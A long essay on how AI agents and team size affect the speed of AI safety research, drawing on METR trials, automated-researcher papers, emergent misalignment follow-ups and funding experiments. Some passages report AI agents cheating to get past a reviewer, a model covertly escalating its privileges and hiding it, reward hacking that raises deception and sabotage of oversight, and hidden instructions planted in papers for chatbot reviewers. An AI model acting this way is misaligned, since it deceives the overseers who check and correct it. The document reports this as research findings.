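The best-known measurement of how AI affects developers' speed is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and developers who could use AI mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 (design quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Developers took 19% longer with AI, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

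METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time the estimates suggested that AI sped developers up, but METR considers them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had chosen not to submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

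METR then tried methods that needed fewer resources. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about both the speed and value of their work.

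| Period | Method | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | Randomised trial, 16 developers | 19% more time (range 2% to 39% more) |
| From August 2025 | Second trial, ten returning developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025 | Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| January 2026 | 5,305 transcripts, seven METR staff | 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks done with Claude Code |
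| February–April 2026 | Survey, 349 workers | Median 3 times faster, 1.4 to 2 times the value |

The transcript figures are rough upper limits. They leave out everything people did without Claude Code, and they count work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample. The speedups in the survey can also overstate the value gained, because a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard that would once have taken days but hardly matters to the project.

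METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. The most useful figure here for planning a project is probably the gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, though it is self-reported and reflects models from early 2026.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Agents seem to do much better when they can test their own ideas against a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and obeying jailbreaks. All ten had public benchmarks.

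For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. The agent read the survey and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the result.
3. Another AI checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.
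4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that improved two benchmarks by 80% and 50% but left a third unchanged scored zero, so the agents gained nothing by specialising in one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

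The best methods scored from 26% on flattery to 96% on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The top method for every problem also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

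Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with humans wasn't fair. The humans couldn't see how well their idea worked and then improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best would still appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. The unseen benchmarks show that the agents' improvements were real, but the comparison is still unfair.

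Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. These figures appear to compare the agents' best ideas with the average human idea. The best human idea on deception closed at least half of the gap.

Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had chosen the problems and benchmarks. The paper's earlier title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader than the current one, which covers only failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure.

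Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating they found produced a reported result. A small team could easily copy their main precautions by keeping one test hidden from the agents and having a separate program do the scoring.

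### What happens when coding is five times faster

Suppose coding takes up 60% of a project and agents make it five times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes

0.4 + 0.6 / 5 = 0.52

or 52% of its former time. If it used to take ten weeks, it now takes 5.2. Only 1.2 of those weeks are coding, and the other four go on choosing experiments, checking results and writing.

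| Ten-week project | Weeks with agents |
|---|---|
| Coding five times faster | 5.2 |
| Coding ten times faster | 4.6 |
| Coding instant | 4 |
| Coding five times faster, everything else twice as fast | 3.2 |
| Coding five times faster, but checking takes 1.5 weeks longer | 6.7 |

Doubling the coding speed again would save only three working days. Checking and judgement now limit how fast the project can move. If an agent misreads the data and the team has to repeat a week of experiments, the team loses more time than the faster coding would save.

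The calculation assumes that the team does exactly the same project as before. When code becomes cheap, a sensible team will use more of it, for instance to add control experiments. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses an economic model that allows for this. If people used to spend a share *β* of their time on coding, and now produce *M* times as much code, their research output grows by a factor of

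*M*^*β*

With *β* = 0.6 and *M* = 5, that gain is 2.6, while finishing the same project in 52% of the time is a gain of only 1.9.

Kwa applied the model to Anthropic, which reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding, the model gives a gain of √8 ≈ 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The gain could be below 2 if much of the new code is just wordier or barely useful. This is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

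### Do agents favour small teams?

Agents could let a small team do work that once needed more people. In the earlier model, where everyone loses an hour a week per colleague, three people have 114 useful hours a week. If agents double what the team gets done in that time, it matches a team of six or seven without agents, and it doesn't have to recruit anyone or hold more meetings.

Agents are also cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $4 an hour in API fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the GPUs. The code is public, so an independent team could run a similar search. The paper has only three authors, including an Anthropic fellow, though they had the company's support.

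A large lab can use the same agents and run thousands at once if it has the computing power. It may also have better models that outsiders can't use yet. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which outsiders couldn't access and which hadn't been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, this work closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model.

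Larger searches also cost more than many small teams can afford. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents worked for 800 hours in total, and their methods did almost as well as training on the correct answers. Tokens and model training cost about $18,000, three quarters of what the three-person team in the grant example had to spend on models and computing over six months.

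There is little direct evidence on who gains more. METR's survey found some signs that people at startups report larger gains than others, but these are their own impressions, and a startup isn't a safety team. Kwa's estimate covers only Anthropic, and nobody seems to have made a similar one for independent teams.

How agents affect a large lab's advantage over a small team probably depends on whether people have to check the work. If each person can properly supervise two experiments at a time, as the MATS fellow found, a team of three can supervise six and a lab of 300 can supervise 600, so the lab keeps its hundredfold advantage. If a program can score the results, the lab can add agents without adding people, and its advantage grows.

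A small team would therefore do better to look for problems that have no benchmark yet. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main gaps in their approach, because their agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. No benchmark for emergent misalignment existed when Betley asked his model about human values.

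## Publishing early and informally

A small team can get a result in two weeks and then wait most of a year for a journal to publish it. Many safety teams therefore post results themselves, sometimes while still running follow-up experiments, and publish formally later or not at all.

### Six routes to readers

| Route | Usual delay once written | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Thread on X | Minutes | Short reactions from anyone |
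| LessWrong or Alignment Forum post | Hours | Detailed comments, often within days |
| Project page with code and data | Hours | Problems that people find when they run the code |
| Preprint | About a day, sometimes weeks | None from the server |
| Conference | Three months or more | Referees' reports, then questions in person |
| Journal | Nine months for emergent misalignment | Referees' reports, which the authors have to answer |

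A team can use several of these for one result, as the emergent misalignment team did.

The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. To join, people have to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. Transformer reports that both sites host detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues.

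A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before peer review. In this field, they nearly always use a free server called arXiv. A paper that arrives by 2 p.m. New York time on a working day can be online at 8 p.m. Volunteer moderators first check that it meets basic scholarly standards, which can cause delays, according to arXiv's page *Availability of submissions*. They don't peer-review the paper and can't give feedback.

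Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. According to Adam Gleave of the non-profit FAR.AI, people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by then.

A journal's referees can demand more evidence. Nature published the *Peer Review File* for the emergent misalignment paper, so anyone can read the referees' reports and the authors' replies. In the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute says the Nature version adds important robustness checks to the original findings.

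Informal readers also prompted at least one good check. Some wondered whether the effect depended on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Betley and colleagues found that base models, which haven't had that training, also became misaligned, and more so than assistant models when tested in the same way.

### The follow-ups to emergent misalignment

Early release saves the most time when studies build on each other. Suppose three groups each need four months, and each can start only after reading the previous group's paper. With preprints, the third group finishes after 12 months. With a three-month delay for each conference paper, it finishes after 18 months, and with a nine-month delay for each journal paper, after 30. Early readers can also point out a mistake while the authors still have the time and money to fix it.

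The emergent misalignment preprint came out on 25 February 2025, and two larger follow-ups appeared in June. Researchers at Imperial College London replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. According to Quanta Magazine, their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time, compared with 5.9% in the original work. The answers were also more coherent. The size of the increase is uncertain because the original rate was 20% on a different set of questions, but the study showed that the effect wasn't limited to code.

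OpenAI published its follow-up on 18 June, 16 weeks after the preprint, with a summary called *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). In the paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight caused more misalignment than insecure code. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones.

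Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that had become more active after the bad training. A feature they call a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppressed the misalignment. Further training on only 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

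An outside team couldn't have done this study on GPT-4o, because the study required the model's activations and part of its original training data. But the paper has nine authors, six of them core contributors, so it was still a small team that finished the work a small outside team had started. If the lab team had first read about the effect in Nature and then taken just as long, its paper would have come out in May 2026.

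The follow-up also tested whether the original measurements had overcounted misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues still found the effect when they used a stricter grader, which didn't count an answer as misaligned merely for expressing a wish for more power, and checked samples by hand.

Results from more realistic training were mixed. Training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent during training. Reward hacking on real coding tasks didn't cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. The reward hacking result is probably more worrying for a lab, because it can happen without anyone choosing malicious data.

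Other groups have reused parts of the original work. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how the subliminal learning team made its misaligned teacher by training GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code dataset. University researchers were still extending the work 18 months after the preprint. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's approach to four open-weight models and made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time by strengthening single features. They then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

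### Activation oracles reach a frontier lab

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. They came from a MATS project that Evans mentored, and the paper appeared on 17 December 2025. Within months, Anthropic had built on the idea to make "activation verbalizers" and was using them to examine Claude Mythos. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method for translating activations into words belongs to the same line of work.

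In one test, Claude Mythos exploited the creation of another agent to get more privileges than it had been given. It didn't mention hiding this in its written reasoning, but the verbalizer described the activations behind some of its code as "cleanup to avoid detection". In another test, the model had seen leaked answers, and the verbalizer's description was about avoiding suspicion. Verbalizers sometimes produce false descriptions, so investigators can use descriptions like these to decide where to look, but not to prove what the model was doing.

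If the activation oracles paper had waited nine months at a journal, it would have come out in September 2026, long after these tests. But the preprint may not be the only reason for the speed. Many of Evans's collaborators also work with labs or later join one, so someone at Anthropic could have known about the method well before December.

### What people hear before anything is published

The MATS fellow avoided two dead ends because of conversations at dinner. Fellows would also hear that a friend at MIT was about to publish on a topic, or get unreleased datasets by messaging someone they knew from college. The programme's online chat included so many researchers that the fellow came to expect any safety paper to have at least one author there.

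Such news can save weeks. In the earlier example, one idea in ten works, each test takes two weeks, and a team needs 20 weeks on average for a success. Suppose that other groups are already working on a third of all ideas and will publish first. A team that doesn't know which ones will need

2 / (0.1 × 2/3) = 30

weeks to find an idea that works and that nobody else has taken. A team that hears the news can skip the taken ideas and still needs only 20. The extra ten weeks aren't a complete waste, because an independent repeat of someone else's result has some value, but they are a lot of time on a six-month grant.

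This is a disadvantage for teams far from Berkeley or London. The fellow came from a country with perhaps ten people in AI safety, and now regrets thinking that good research was possible without a good network.

A small team far from the main research hubs could post a one-page plan on LessWrong before starting and ask whether anyone is already doing the work. Somebody might take the idea, but that seems a smaller risk than spending two months on a project that another group is about to publish. The team could also send one member to a fellowship. "Emergent Misalignment" lists affiliations in Warsaw, Toronto, London and Berkeley, so one or two well-connected members may be enough. Distant teams get preprints and forum posts on the same day as everyone else, so they have the most to gain when other groups publish early.

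### Mistakes and exaggeration

Informal results reach readers before anyone independent has checked them. Authors can correct them quickly. For example, one interpretability researcher lowered an estimate of the speedup from AI tools after two months. But people who read only the first estimate still have the wrong number. Some challenges also take much longer, such as the LoRA objection to subliminal learning.

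Exaggeration is harder to correct than a wrong number. One group of researchers, quoted in Transformer, fears that studies of "scheming" AI will repeat the mistakes of ape language research 50 years ago. A small, overlapping set of authors writes most of these papers, and they already expect very powerful AI soon, so they may see rogue behaviour too readily. The critics take the risk seriously and want stronger evidence for that reason.

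People can also draw very different conclusions from the same sound experiment. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta that emergent misalignment supports the suspicion that all alignment methods are "highly superficial". Röttger thinks it matters less in practice, because well-intentioned fine-tuning rarely causes it and someone with bad intentions can already train a model to misbehave. OpenAI's results with human-written text support his point about well-intentioned fine-tuning, though its results on reward hacking are less reassuring.

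Social media may also reward the wrong research. Gleave points out that researchers have less reason to publish at conferences if their standing depends on likes on Twitter. A model that praises Nazis will get more attention than a careful experiment that finds nothing. Evans considers it critical that results be extremely clear and not depend on differences between tiny effects. Such results prevent many false alarms, but they also fit easily into a short thread, so readers can't easily tell whether a striking result came from an effort to be rigorous or to get attention.

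### Is the field too insular?

Transformer's broader complaint is that AI safety is insular, with its own funders, training programmes and places to publish. Many of its researchers live near each other and share offices, friends and sometimes homes. This can make groupthink look like agreement and let a few ideas take over the field. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders.

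Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. These researchers come close to conceding the academics' criticism when they say they already work with everyone they want to talk to. They also say that they don't know how to write such papers, and that they are too busy or don't want to.

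AI safety researchers have some good reasons to publish informally. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", so researchers who wanted useful comments had to find them elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works badly. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and some overworked reviewers leave it to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned this and also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a chatbot. Informal work is usually free to read and often gets more discussion than a conference paper.

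Emergent misalignment shows that a team can publish informally and still reach outside researchers. Researchers at Imperial College and OpenAI built on the preprint within four months, and the later Nature paper reached scientists who don't read LessWrong. However, a result this dramatic would have attracted outsiders almost anywhere it was published. A team with a useful but dull finding probably has more to gain from writing it up for an academic audience.

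### The limit on preprints

Posting a preprint has become harder in the past year. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that hadn't been peer reviewed. Gault (2026) reports for 404 Media that since January 2026 new authors have also needed an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough.

In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI writing, such as invented references. After the ban, they have to get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it on arXiv, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

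On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, with no more than three awaiting a decision. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). The server received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 support requests. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small share of authors were submitting many poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks. Submissions still rose by 4% to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

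The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone listed on it, so a research lead who co-authors many papers can avoid reaching it by letting the first authors submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. A team of four could submit eight papers a month, far more than it is likely to write.

People who work alone with AI agents are more likely to reach the limit, especially because rejected papers count towards it. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much research enters the record, even though someone with AI tools can go from a question to a result in days.

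The ban is a bigger risk for a busy lead, because it can fall on every listed author. Suppose a lead signs 12 papers a year and each has a 1% chance of containing an invented reference that leads to a ban. The chance of at least one ban in a year is then

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

The lead can reduce this risk by having someone open every reference before the paper goes out. The endorsement rule is harder on a new team with no published members or contacts, because it must find an established author willing to vouch for it. Until then, the team can post its work on LessWrong or its own website.

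## Testing whether small size caused the speed

People learn about small teams mostly from what those teams publish, so they hear about emergent misalignment but not about three people who spent the same winter on an idea that didn't work. Because of this survivorship bias, a list of famous results from small teams would look much the same whether or not being small makes a team faster.

### Small teams vary more

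Even if every failure were public, the fastest teams would mostly be small. Suppose each person's output varies by chance around the same mean, whatever the size of their team, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. If people vary independently, the average output per person in a team of *n* has a standard deviation of

1/√*n*

| | Teams of 4 | Teams of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the team's average | 0.5 | 0.2 |
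| Teams in 100 that beat the mean by 0.6 or more | 11.5 | 0.13 |
| Teams in 100 that fall short of it by 0.6 or more | 11.5 | 0.13 |

A list of the fastest teams would include about 85 small teams for every large one, even though size has no effect on anyone's output in this example. An equal number of small teams would do very badly, but the list would leave them out. Even if working in a small team lowered everyone's output by 0.2, 5.5 in 100 small teams would still pass the mark, about 40 for every large team that did.

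The calculation exaggerates the difference if teammates' outputs rise and fall together, for instance because they share a lead. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two teammates, 19 in 100 small teams and 15 in 100 large ones would pass the mark. So by chance alone, a small team is much more likely to pass than a large organisation with many leads, but only slightly more likely than a large team under one lead.

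Schools show the same pattern. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) describes how the Gates Foundation began supporting small schools in the late 1990s. Supporters pointed out that small schools were unusually common among those with the best results. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. In proportion to their number, the smallest 3% would have made up one or two of the 50 schools with the best fifth-grade reading scores. They made up six, but also nine of the worst 50.

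Overall, school size made no apparent difference to fifth-graders. Eleventh-graders did better on average in larger schools, perhaps because those schools can offer more subjects and specialist teachers. In 2005 the foundation moved away from splitting up large schools.

A research funder may welcome variation in results more than a school district would, since one great result can make up for many failures. That is a reason to fund many small teams, but it isn't evidence that small size makes any of them fast.

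### Projects nobody hears about

If Betley had given up when OpenAI's system rejected his training file, outsiders would probably never have known about the experiment. Many projects do end that way. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, a spring 2026 attempt to list every AI safety organisation, describes many websites apparently started in a burst of enthusiasm and then abandoned. But it also mentions hearing later that one of them might be quietly doing something, so a project that goes silent hasn't necessarily failed.

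Frontier labs' failures are at least as well hidden as those of small teams, because outsiders rarely learn that a project inside a company has begun. Missing failures therefore don't always favour small teams in a comparison, but nobody can work out either group's success rate from papers alone.

### Strong people before the project starts

MATS offered places to about 5.5% of its applicants in summer 2026. If a programme that selective ranks applicants by a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with their real ability, the people it admits will be about one standard deviation more able than the average applicant before they start. They may produce papers quickly because of that ability, and they might have been just as quick in a group of 20.

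Researchers can't easily remove this difference by adjusting for people's backgrounds. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection process and found that application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. A programming test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The percentages would probably be higher if MATS had also admitted weak applicants, but most of what makes a fellow good still seems to be missing from applications.

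Selection also affects who leads small teams. A lead with a strong reputation can often choose how large a team to run, and some prefer to stay small. Nobody knows how fast Owain Evans would be with a staff of 20, so comparing Truthful AI with an average 20-person team would not separate the effect of team size from the effect of having Evans as lead.

Counting output per person creates a similar problem, because each group has only one lead. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, collected data on 398 life science groups at UK universities. Over five years, a group with a lead and *x* other people published on average about

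10.1 + 1.9*x*

papers. A group of four published about 16, or 4.0 per person, while a group of 12 published 31, or 2.6 per person. The small group looks about 50% more productive per head, but the eleventh extra person added as many papers as the first. Cook and colleagues found no sign that larger groups were less efficient, and think the lead simply contributes more than anyone else. They recommend paying for more leads with small groups, though they expect this to lower the average quality of leads.

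### Easier questions and unlisted help

A team may be small because its question is easy. Four people can't take over the labs' work on making existing models behave better, so they pick something they can finish, such as training a model on a few thousand short examples. If a team of four gets an answer in two weeks while a department spends two years making a model reliably honest, the difference in speed may come entirely from how hard the questions are.

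Reviews of the field can make this worse. Arb Research admits that its review mostly covers "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people already know how to write a paper about. These problems often suit a small team.

A team may also have outside help that isn't included in its headcount. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, manages research expenses for 26 groups and pays some researchers' living costs. The groups would otherwise have to do that administration themselves.

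A mentor can change when the timing starts. If the mentor supplies the research question, as at Anthropic, the fellows' four months don't include any weeks spent finding it, but an independent team that starts without a question has to count those weeks.

### How many small projects were there?

To judge how impressive the successes are, a funder needs a denominator, the number of small projects that could have succeeded. No complete list exists, but a rough estimate for technical projects in 2025 is possible:

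- The 37 small organisations in the 2025 count probably ran one to three projects each.
- MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and at least 73 people took part in the winter round before it. With one or two fellows per project, that is 85 to 170 projects.
- SPAR is a part-time, remote programme that pairs newcomers with mentors for three months. SPAR (2025) advertised more than 40 projects from its spring round, and SPAR offered more than 80 in the autumn. About 60% were technical if the mix was like that of spring 2026, when SPAR had more than 130 projects.
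- If 50 to 100 of Anthropic's fellows took part in 2025, they had 25 to 100 projects.
- LASR Labs and the other fellowships might add 20 to 80, which is a guess.

| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Small organisations | 37 | 111 |
| MATS | 85 | 170 |
| SPAR | 70 | 80 |
| Anthropic fellows | 25 | 100 |
| Other fellowships | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 237 | 541 |

Some projects appear twice. For example, Daniel Tan's work on emergent misalignment belonged to both MATS and Truthful AI's project. Counting people instead of projects would produce more overlap, because 21.5% of the 647 fellowship alumni in *Where do AI safety fellows go?* had done more than one fellowship. Allowing for the overlap, there were probably between 200 and 500 small projects in 2025, not counting those inside frontier labs and universities.

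The number of projects that produced work others built on is harder to estimate. If half of the projects published something, and between a tenth and a quarter of those got a serious follow-up from another group, the number is between 10 and about 60. Those shares are guesses. A funder could replace them with measured ones by checking what happened to 50 projects picked at random from old programme lists.

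Even this rough denominator lets us estimate how often luck alone would give one group several well-known results. Three of the best-known small-team results of 2025 were emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and activation oracles, and Evans was involved in all three. Suppose each project had an independent 1% chance of becoming that well known. A group with 20 projects would then have three or more such successes about 0.1% of the time. Even if all 500 projects belonged to 25 such groups, the chance that at least one group would have three or more is only 2.5%.

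The three projects weren't really independent, because they shared people and methods, and the first one's fame probably drew attention to the others. Still, pure luck is a poor explanation for so many successes around one lead. So is size, because dozens of other teams were just as small. The people, their contacts and their choice of topic seem more likely causes.

### Following everyone, not only the successes

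One good test is to choose the teams before anyone knows how they will do, then follow all of them. MATS did part of this in *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, tracking whole cohorts up to May 2026. Of 199 fellows from the fifth to seventh rounds, 146 (73%) had published something. The figure for the same rounds was 78% in MATS's voluntary 2025 alumni survey.

The gap between the tracker and the survey is fairly small overall, although the survey's respondents had less time to publish. But a small sample of volunteers can be very misleading. The gap was much larger for the fifth round alone, where all ten respondents had published but only 33 of the tracker's 51 fellows had.

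The tracker measures whether people publish, not how quickly a team gets results. To measure speed, a programme would also have to record when each project started, when it got its first informative result and whether anyone used that result. Ideally it would also record how difficult each question seemed before knowing the answer.

### Comparing like with like

Another test is to compare the same lead before and after the team grows, which removes differences between leads. Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author to study originality, but nobody seems to have done this for the speed of safety research. Timaeus, now part of the much larger Resolution, would be a good team to follow. Kairos, which runs SPAR, had three people in January 2026 and has since raised $50 million and opened ten roles. It trains researchers instead of doing research, but it could still compare how long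 it takes to launch a new programme before and after it grows.

Teams tend to grow just after a success, though, and success usually involves some luck. If luck accounts for half of the variation in teams' speed, teams that were two standard deviations faster than the mean will on average be only one standard deviation faster next time, even if growth does no harm. The comparison therefore also needs to include teams that did equally well but stayed small. AI tools also improve over the same period, which could hide a real loss of speed.

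Another test is to compare small teams inside labs with small teams outside them, because they differ in their surroundings but not their size. It is hard to find two that started on the same question at the same time, but a surprising preprint gives everyone a common start date. The follow-ups to emergent misalignment from Imperial College London and OpenAI are one such pair. One pair can't settle the question, but researchers could collect dozens and compare the delays between preprint and follow-up.

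Funding decisions allow a different kind of comparison, because applicants who just missed a grant are probably about as good as those who just got one. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true* describes a study that compared such groups across several funders. Initially rejected applicants had a higher citation impact when they applied again, but this was probably because only some of them reapplied. A safety funder making this comparison would have to follow everyone it rejected, including those who left the field.

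### Allocating money at random

A lottery removes most of these problems. In 2013 New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery to choose among applicants who had passed peer review. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (2024). Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (plausible range 0.67 to 1.39) and got 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

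These results are compatible with funding having no effect or with it raising the number of papers by more than a third. Unfunded researchers may also have found money elsewhere. A safety funder with 20 grants would learn even less from one round, so several funders would have to combine their results.

The Austrian Science Fund also uses a lottery, in a programme that funds risky ideas with €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that citations varied more between its projects than between projects with ordinary grants, and that about a quarter of the recipients said they had not achieved their original aims. Both results suggest that the programme supported risky work, as intended, but the variation in citations may also come from the size of the grants. Smaller grants probably produce fewer papers each, and averages over fewer papers vary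 more, as in Wainer's schools.

### Allocating team size at random

Researchers have also assigned people to teams of different sizes. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016), 47 teams of one to 32 people had an hour to map typhoon damage using 1,567 Twitter messages. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone and tended to choose easier parts of the job, but the largest teams still did better than the same number of people working separately.

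Other experiments have been less favourable to teams. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration in performing complex tasks* (Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2023) found that pairs working on a citizen science task improved with practice but mostly did no better than individuals. *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform a group of individuals working alone?*, from the University of Pennsylvania, summarises an experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues which suggests that whether teams do better depends on the task. For tasks with many interacting parts, the benefits of sharing the work may outweigh the effort of coordinating it.

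In these experiments, random allocation proved practical and smaller groups had no general advantage. But mapping a typhoon for an hour is much easier to divide than a research project, and the participants had no research lead.

Evidence from real research is just as mixed. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 51 papers on whether larger research units are more productive. Gains from size were more common than losses, but most gains were for whole universities and institutes. Of the 12 papers that studied research teams and reached a single overall result, three found gains, three found losses and three found no effect. Two found that medium-sized teams did best, and one was unclear.

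A fellowship could run a better experiment by randomly assigning fellows to teams of two or four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in speed, it would need about 63 teams of each size, or 378 fellows. MATS has about 360 places a year, so it would need slightly more than a year's fellows. That would be hard but possible, especially if several programmes shared the work.

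The programme would have to decide how to divide the mentors' time. If each team gets an hour a week, each member of a pair gets twice as much attention as each member of a team of four. If each team gets an hour for every two fellows, the team of four gets two hours. A funder choosing between two small teams and one larger team probably cares more about the second experiment, which keeps the total cost per fellow the same.

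### Questions to ask about a fast team

A funder who hears that a team was fast because it was small can check the claim with a few questions:

- What did people time, and did they start when someone first had the idea or when the team began work?
- How many projects did the same team drop or leave unpublished?
- How many other teams of this size were trying something similar, and what happened to them?
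- Who chose the team members, and from how many applicants?
- Has this lead worked in a larger group, and how fast was that work?
- Could a large team have divided this question up, or did each step depend on the one before?
- Who helped without appearing in the headcount, and who paid for the models, desks and administration?
- Did the team do it again, on a question that didn't grow out of the first success?
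- What result would have convinced the person making the claim that size didn't matter?

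## Setting up small fast teams on purpose

A funder who thinks the right conditions made a team fast may want to recreate those conditions elsewhere. Companies, charities and governments have tried this since the 1940s, mostly outside AI, and some have recorded what went wrong.

### Lockheed's Skunk Works

In June 1943 Kelly Johnson, an engineer at the aircraft company Lockheed, promised the US Army a prototype jet fighter, the XP-80, within 180 days. Lockheed's chairman doubted the project would produce anything and told him to find his own staff and space. Johnson took 22 engineers he trusted from around the company, bought a small machine shop for its tools and put up a circus tent next to the wind tunnel. The group became the Skunk Works, Lockheed's department for experimental aircraft.

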